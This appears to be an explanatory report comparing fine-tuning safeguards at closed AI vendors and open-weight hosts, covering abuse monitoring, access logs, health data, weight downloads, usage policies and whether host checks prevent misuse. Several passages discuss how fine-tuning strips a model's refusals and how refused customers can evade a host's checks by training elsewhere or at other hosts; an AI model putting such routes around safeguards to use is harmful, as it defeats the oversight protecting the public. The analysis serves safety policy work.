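Microsoft's reviewers can open prompts and answers from live requests only after the monitoring system has flagged them or linked them to a possibly abusive pattern. They look up individual requests from secured workstations, and a team manager must approve access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there.

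Microsoft lets customers approved for modified monitoring opt out of human review and storage, rather than asking for consent in each case. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

Asking for a customer's consent to review training files after each flag would be a reasonable compromise, but a refusal would be weak evidence of malice. Suppose 80% of the 200 honest customers agree to a review and are cleared, while all 9 malicious ones refuse. About 82% of those who refuse (40 of 49) would then be honest. The provider could offer customers who refuse other ways to resolve the flag, such as review by an outside lawyer or a stricter test of the tuned model.

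Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards go further and send alerts to the customer's own staff. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account under its own keys while Anthropic's software does the monitoring. This should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model, since the alert would go to the people responsible. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives the alert and can act on it.

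OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw privacy options. It can notify an approved customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention. In most such cases, it would keep encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may let people read the exchanges that its classifiers flag.

### Logs of who looked

An access log records who opened which data and when. This makes snooping easier to discover, though it doesn't hide any data from reviewers. Anthropic says it records every human access to retained conversations in a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify, and eligible customers can get access logs of their own.

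One way to make such a log hard to alter is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing an old log entry would change every later hash, so a customer who had saved yesterday's hash would notice. But the hash chain can't reveal an access that nobody logged. It also shows only that someone looked at the data, so the customer still has to judge whether the reason was good.

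Microsoft gives customers a simpler check. A customer who has turned off storage for abuse monitoring can confirm in the Azure portal that the "ContentLogging" setting is false. This would catch an administrative mistake, but the customer still has to trust that Microsoft's software applies the setting.

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from the companies that built them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its new design. It also points out that data hidden from employees aren't necessarily hidden from the company's software, which has to read them to scan them.

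### Health records and personal data

A US hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient records for it. OpenAI offers one with a healthcare addendum, and customers who have signed it can send patient data to eligible services, in some cases even if OpenAI retains the data. But fine-tuning jobs don't qualify for any of the special retention options the addendum refers to. An agreement that covers a hospital's chatbot may therefore not cover its training file, and the hospital should get OpenAI's written confirmation before uploading the file.

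European law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* calls Microsoft the processor for prompts and outputs on its hosted catalog models. Scanning a file as part of a service the customer ordered fits that role fairly easily. Keeping the file to search for misuse across other customers' accounts fits less easily, because the provider would arguably be pursuing its own purpose and might need a separate legal basis. Keeping a fingerprint instead of the file may not avoid the problem if someone could use it to recover a patient's record.

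Removing personal details before upload would help under both systems. OpenAI's Privacy Filter model finds names, contact details, account numbers and passwords in text and can replace them with placeholders. A hospital that wants to teach a model its style of discharge letter probably doesn't need real names, and the provider can still check the rest of the text for harmful content. But the filter will miss some details, and a rare diagnosis combined with a date and a small town may identify a patient even without a name.

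If a patient asks a hospital to erase their data, deleting the training file may not be enough, because a tuned model can memorize unusual passages. The hospital might also have to delete the model and train a new one without that patient's record.

The law can also require a provider to keep data that a customer wants deleted. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI retains images flagged as possible abuse material in live requests and has people review them, even for customers with Zero Data Retention.

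## How open-weight hosts compare with closed-model vendors

A hospital that can't get acceptable privacy terms from a vendor can download an open-weight model and tune it on its own computers, so patient records never reach an outside company. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that this arrangement gives organizations more flexibility over hosting and costs than most closed models do. But no provider then screens the training file, tests the tuned model or watches how people use it.

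Many customers want an open-weight model without having to run the hardware, so they pay a host to train it. The host can apply any safeguard that a closed-model vendor can, as long as the model stays on its machines. The most important difference is whether customers can download the tuned weights. Once they do, the host's filters and monitoring no longer apply, and the host can't suspend the model.

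### Where the host's control ends

When an OpenAI fine-tuning job produces a checkpoint, the customer receives the name of a model to call, according to OpenAI's *Checkpoints* reference. The weights stay with OpenAI. Together AI, which trains and serves open-weight models, lets customers download the weights of their fine-tuned models. Its *Deploy a fine-tuned model* explains that a customer who trained an adapter can download it alone or merged into a complete model, and can also download checkpoints from the middle of training. Fireworks AI, a similar company, explains in *Deploying Trained Models* how customers can download the base model and the adapter and merge them.

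A closed vendor that approves a harmful model by mistake can still catch it while serving it. Suppose a pre-serving test catches 60% of harmful models, and live filters and monitoring stop 80% of the rest before they do serious damage. The vendor would miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of harmful models. An open-weight host with the same test would miss 40% if every customer downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere.

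A host that allows downloads should therefore test the model and every downloadable checkpoint before releasing the weights. Fireworks AI also serves adapters that customers trained elsewhere. A check on training data can't cover those, so the host would have to test each adapter or filter its answers.

Some hosts also give customers much more control over training. Tinker, a tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers supply their own loss functions and write their own training loops. The limits on learning rate and epochs described earlier are hard to apply when customers write the training loop. The host can still compare the weights before and after training, because the computation runs on machines it controls.

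Tinker customers can query a model while it is still training, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement. A safety test at the end of training would come too late to cover those queries.

Suspension can still keep a customer from getting the weights, but only if the host acts before the customer downloads them. In its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines promises to try to keep stored data and weights available for download for 30 days after a contract ends. It doesn't extend that promise to customers whose contracts it terminates for breaking the rules.

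### What the hosts document

The table compares the hosts' own documents with those of OpenAI and Microsoft, except for the entry on Fireworks AI's usage rules, which relies on a third-party summary. "Not documented" means the listed documents cover that stage of the job but describe no such safeguard. A dash means the documents do not cover that stage, so they give no evidence either way. In both cases, the host may still have the safeguard.

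| Host | Customer can take the weights | Data check for harm | Test before use | Live filter | Identity or admission check | Usage rules | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Yes | — | Not documented | Not documented | — | — | Deployment guide, undated |
| Fireworks AI | Yes | — | Not documented | Not documented | — | Yes | Guides, undated; terms, 10 July 2026 |
| Tinker (Thinking Machines) | Yes, for listed open models | Right to review, no duty | Not documented | Not documented | Accurate details required | Yes | Service terms, 10 January 2026 |
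| Hugging Face | Yes, it distributes public weights | — | — | — | — | — | Inkling model card, 15 July 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, open-weight models | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Customers can turn it off | — | — | Announcement, 11 December 2025; filter guide, undated |
| Amazon Bedrock, open-weight models | — | — | — | — | — | — | Tuning guide, undated (list as of July 2026) |
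| Microsoft, OpenAI models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by default | Invitation for GPT-5 | Yes | Guides, undated |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Few details | ID for some models in 2025 | Yes | Guides, undated; policies effective 20 November 2026 |

Thinking Machines has the most informative terms of the open-weight hosts. It reserves the right to review a customer's data and activity, by software or by hand, but accepts no obligation to do so. It can suspend an account immediately for breaking its usage policy or creating a security risk. Customers must give accurate account details and may not hide their identity, but the terms don't describe any check of identity documents. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that the company dropped its waitlist on 12 December 2025, so customers no longer need an invitation to sign up.

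The same terms forbid customers from uploading legally protected data, including health and financial information. Uploading the hospital's discharge letters would break that rule, and uploading the insurer's claims letters might. A large customer could negotiate different terms, since Thinking Machines lets a separate enterprise agreement override the standard ones. Otherwise, the hospital would have to remove the protected information before uploading the letters or train the model on its own machines.

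Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs on its managed service for supervised and preference tuning, and directs customers to a separate training interface. The old service evaluated a tuned model on examples held back from the customer's own file, a check that could easily miss weakened refusals. Fireworks AI's terms let it suspend an account without notice or cause, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas that no person had checked.

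Together AI can fetch and train any compatible public model from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers publish model weights. A customer can therefore start from a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. As with a chain of tuning jobs, the host should compare the tuned model with the original developer's version, if it can identify one.

Microsoft added Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B to its tuning service in late 2025 and announced that Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B would follow. In *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, AliciaFrame (2025) promised customers the same experience as with OpenAI's models but didn't mention safety checks or weight downloads. It is unclear whether Microsoft's checks on OpenAI models also cover Qwen and Llama.

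Amazon's tuning service also offers both closed and open-weight models, and customers may have to follow the model developer's rules as well as Amazon's. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Anthropic's models to follow Anthropic's usage policy. A customer who switches models on the same host can therefore face different rules.

### Rules for weights on someone else's computer

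A developer can attach rules to public weights. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight model. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers anyone who downloads the model or uses a modified version. It forbids helping to build weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and removing the model's safety measures to produce prohibited content. It also bans automated decisions that affect people's rights in finance, employment, insurance and several other fields, so the bank in the earlier example couldn't let a tuned Inkling decide loan applications by itself.

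*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) discusses how hard usage policies are to enforce in general. Enforcement is even harder when the model runs on someone else's computer, because the developer can't see the requests or switch the model off. Inkling's license, Apache 2.0, doesn't itself restrict how people use the weights, so it may also be unclear how far the separate usage policy binds someone who gets a copy from a third party.

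Thinking Machines sets different rules for its own models in different products. Its January service terms bar customers from downloading the company's own weights without its written agreement, and the terms of a free research service forbid customers from tuning or downloading them. Yet anyone can download Inkling, one of these models, from Hugging Face. A buyer or regulator therefore has to check each model on each service, because the developer's name isn't enough to tell whether the weights can be downloaded.

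### Why the value of these safeguards is disputed

Skeptics argue that a host's safeguards add little when the base weights are public, because a customer who is turned away can train the same model elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concedes part of this argument. It says that an open-weight model's refusals can't count as a durable safeguard, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

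Supporters reply that hosts provide computing power, skill and convenience that many would-be misusers lack. The two sides mostly disagree about one number, the probability *r* that a refused customer obtains a harmful model some other way. For each harmful job that a provider stops,

harm prevented = H − r × A

Here H is the expected harm from the model the customer wanted, and A is the expected harm from the best alternative. For an open-weight host, the alternative is usually the same model, so A equals H and the formula becomes H × (1 − r). If H is 10 units, stopping the job prevents 1 unit of harm when r is 0.9 and 7 units when r is 0.3.

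A closed vendor has an extra advantage if its model is more capable than anything the refused customer can download, because refusing the job then prevents more harm. Suppose the closed model could cause 15 units of harm and the open alternative 10. Even with r at 0.9, refusing the job would prevent 15 − (0.9 × 10) = 6 units. The extra advantage disappears if the open model is just as dangerous.

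Thinking Machines also defends hosted tuning, on the grounds that a provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* argues that online access in general makes misuse substantially easier to prevent. Both arguments concern models whose weights the provider keeps. They are good reasons for a developer to offer hosted tuning before deciding whether to publish the weights, but much weaker reasons for safeguards at a host whose customers can download all the weights.

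### What it takes to train elsewhere

The hardware needed depends greatly on the model. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on a single high-end gaming card. Many of the models that lost their refusals in the experiments described earlier were about this size. If a host refuses to tune such a model, the customer faces only a small obstacle.

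Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so its full weights take up 1.95 terabytes. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running the full version takes 16 Nvidia H200 data-center chips or eight newer B300s. A compressed version needs eight H200s or four B300s. Training an adapter requires extra memory for the calculations.

At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, 16 H200s would cost $48 an hour, or a few hundred dollars for a day of trial and error. That would deter someone acting on a whim, but not an organized group. Access can be a bigger obstacle than price. Microsoft lets customers tune open-weight models on virtual machines they provide, but says this requires high computing quotas that many customers lack. Microsoft has a commercial reason to steer customers towards its fully hosted option, but an unapproved account probably would have trouble reserving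 16 scarce chips.

Hosted training is far cheaper for a small job. Microsoft's prices start at $1.70 per million input tokens. At that rate, the insurer's 1.5 million training tokens would cost about $2.55. AliciaFrame's announcement also offered a half-price tier for jobs that Microsoft can interrupt, with up to ten running at once. These low prices help students and small companies, but they also mean that a host can't rely on cost to discourage misuse.

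The skill required is harder to measure. Fireworks AI warns in its guide that an adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, which may differ from the public copy, and that compressing merged weights with the wrong method can silently make the model worse. A beginner could lose days to mistakes like these. But the same guide gives the commands for doing it correctly, so this obstacle probably stops casual users more than patient ones.

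A refused customer may not need any hardware, because another host may accept the job. If four hosts each catch 90% of harmful jobs and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one accepts a given job is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

So r would be at least a third for a customer willing to try all four hosts, and higher if one of them doesn't check at all. If the hosts use the same filter, r could be lower, because they would tend to catch and miss the same files. Hosts could share fingerprints of rejected files to make it harder to resubmit them elsewhere, but that would raise the confidentiality problems described earlier and could spread one host's mistaken rejection to the others.

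These calculations don't show what r is. Finding out would require tracking what people do after a refusal. Hardware requirements and prices are only indirect evidence.

### How far open-weight models trail

Benchmark results in the Inkling model card allow a rough comparison as of July 2026. The card covers six open-weight models and three closed ones (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table gives the best score in each group.

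| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 57.0% | 77.3% |

The gap ranges from 3 percentage points on science questions to about 20 on factual ones. The gap in factual knowledge limits what an open-weight model without refusals can reveal, though a person could make up for some of it by giving the model a search tool. These tests don't measure dangerous abilities directly, so the gap in those abilities could be larger or smaller.

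Refusals differ much less among the original models. All nine scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, so an open-weight model can look about as safe as a closed one before fine-tuning. Scores varied far more on FORTRESS, another test, which uses adversarial prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%, Inkling 78.0% and Claude Fable 5 96.0%.

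Closed-model vendors don't list any of the three closed models in the table for tuning, so the gap overstates what their tuning safeguards currently protect. The tunable GPT-4.1 family dates from April 2025, and the best downloadable models have probably overtaken it. If so, a determined misuser would have little reason to choose GPT-4.1. Safeguards matter more for GPT-5, which Microsoft restricts, and would matter most if a vendor opened its newest model to tuning.

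Thinking Machines tried to measure the danger of its own model more directly. Before releasing Inkling, it trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models provided. It also had four outside organizations test the released model, including FAR.AI for weapons and cyber risks.

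This is a reasonable way to decide on a release because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. However, it compares Inkling only with other downloadable models, so it doesn't show that any of them is safe. If each new release only has to match the most dangerous model available, one careless release could lower the standard for all later releases. Thinking Machines calls such a finding important but not sufficient.

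### Who the safeguards help

Skeptics are probably right that a host's checks do little to stop a skilled misuser who wants a small open-weight model, since that person can train it elsewhere. The case for checks is stronger for very large models, which a refused customer would need scarce hardware to train, and for people who use a host because they don't know how to train a model themselves.

Warnings are most useful to customers who weaken a model by accident, like the company behind the high-school chatbot. Such a customer doesn't want to train the same unsafe model elsewhere, so a warning is just as useful when the base model's weights are public. It is also just as useful when the customer can download the fine-tuned model, as long as the warning arrives before the download.

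An open-weight host should be more careful than a closed-model vendor about rejecting data outright, because people who build safety tools also depend on open-weight tuning. OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defense tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A strict filter could block the training data for both kinds of project, while a skilled attacker could tune a model elsewhere.

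Testing the tuned model and reporting the result would burden these customers much less. The host could include the results with the downloaded weights, and would need to withhold the weights only in severe cases. If the model will serve the public, the host could also supply a separate filter to run alongside it. Thinking Machines recommends such a filter in its model card for Inkling and names Llama Guard as a compatible choice, but once the customer has downloaded the weights, the customer decides whether to use the filter.

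Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, which would still help after someone downloads it. Thinking Machines cites early experiments in which removing weapons-related documents from the original training text lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. It cautions that a capable model might infer the missing information. A customer could also try to put the information back through fine-tuning, but would first have to find the dangerous material.
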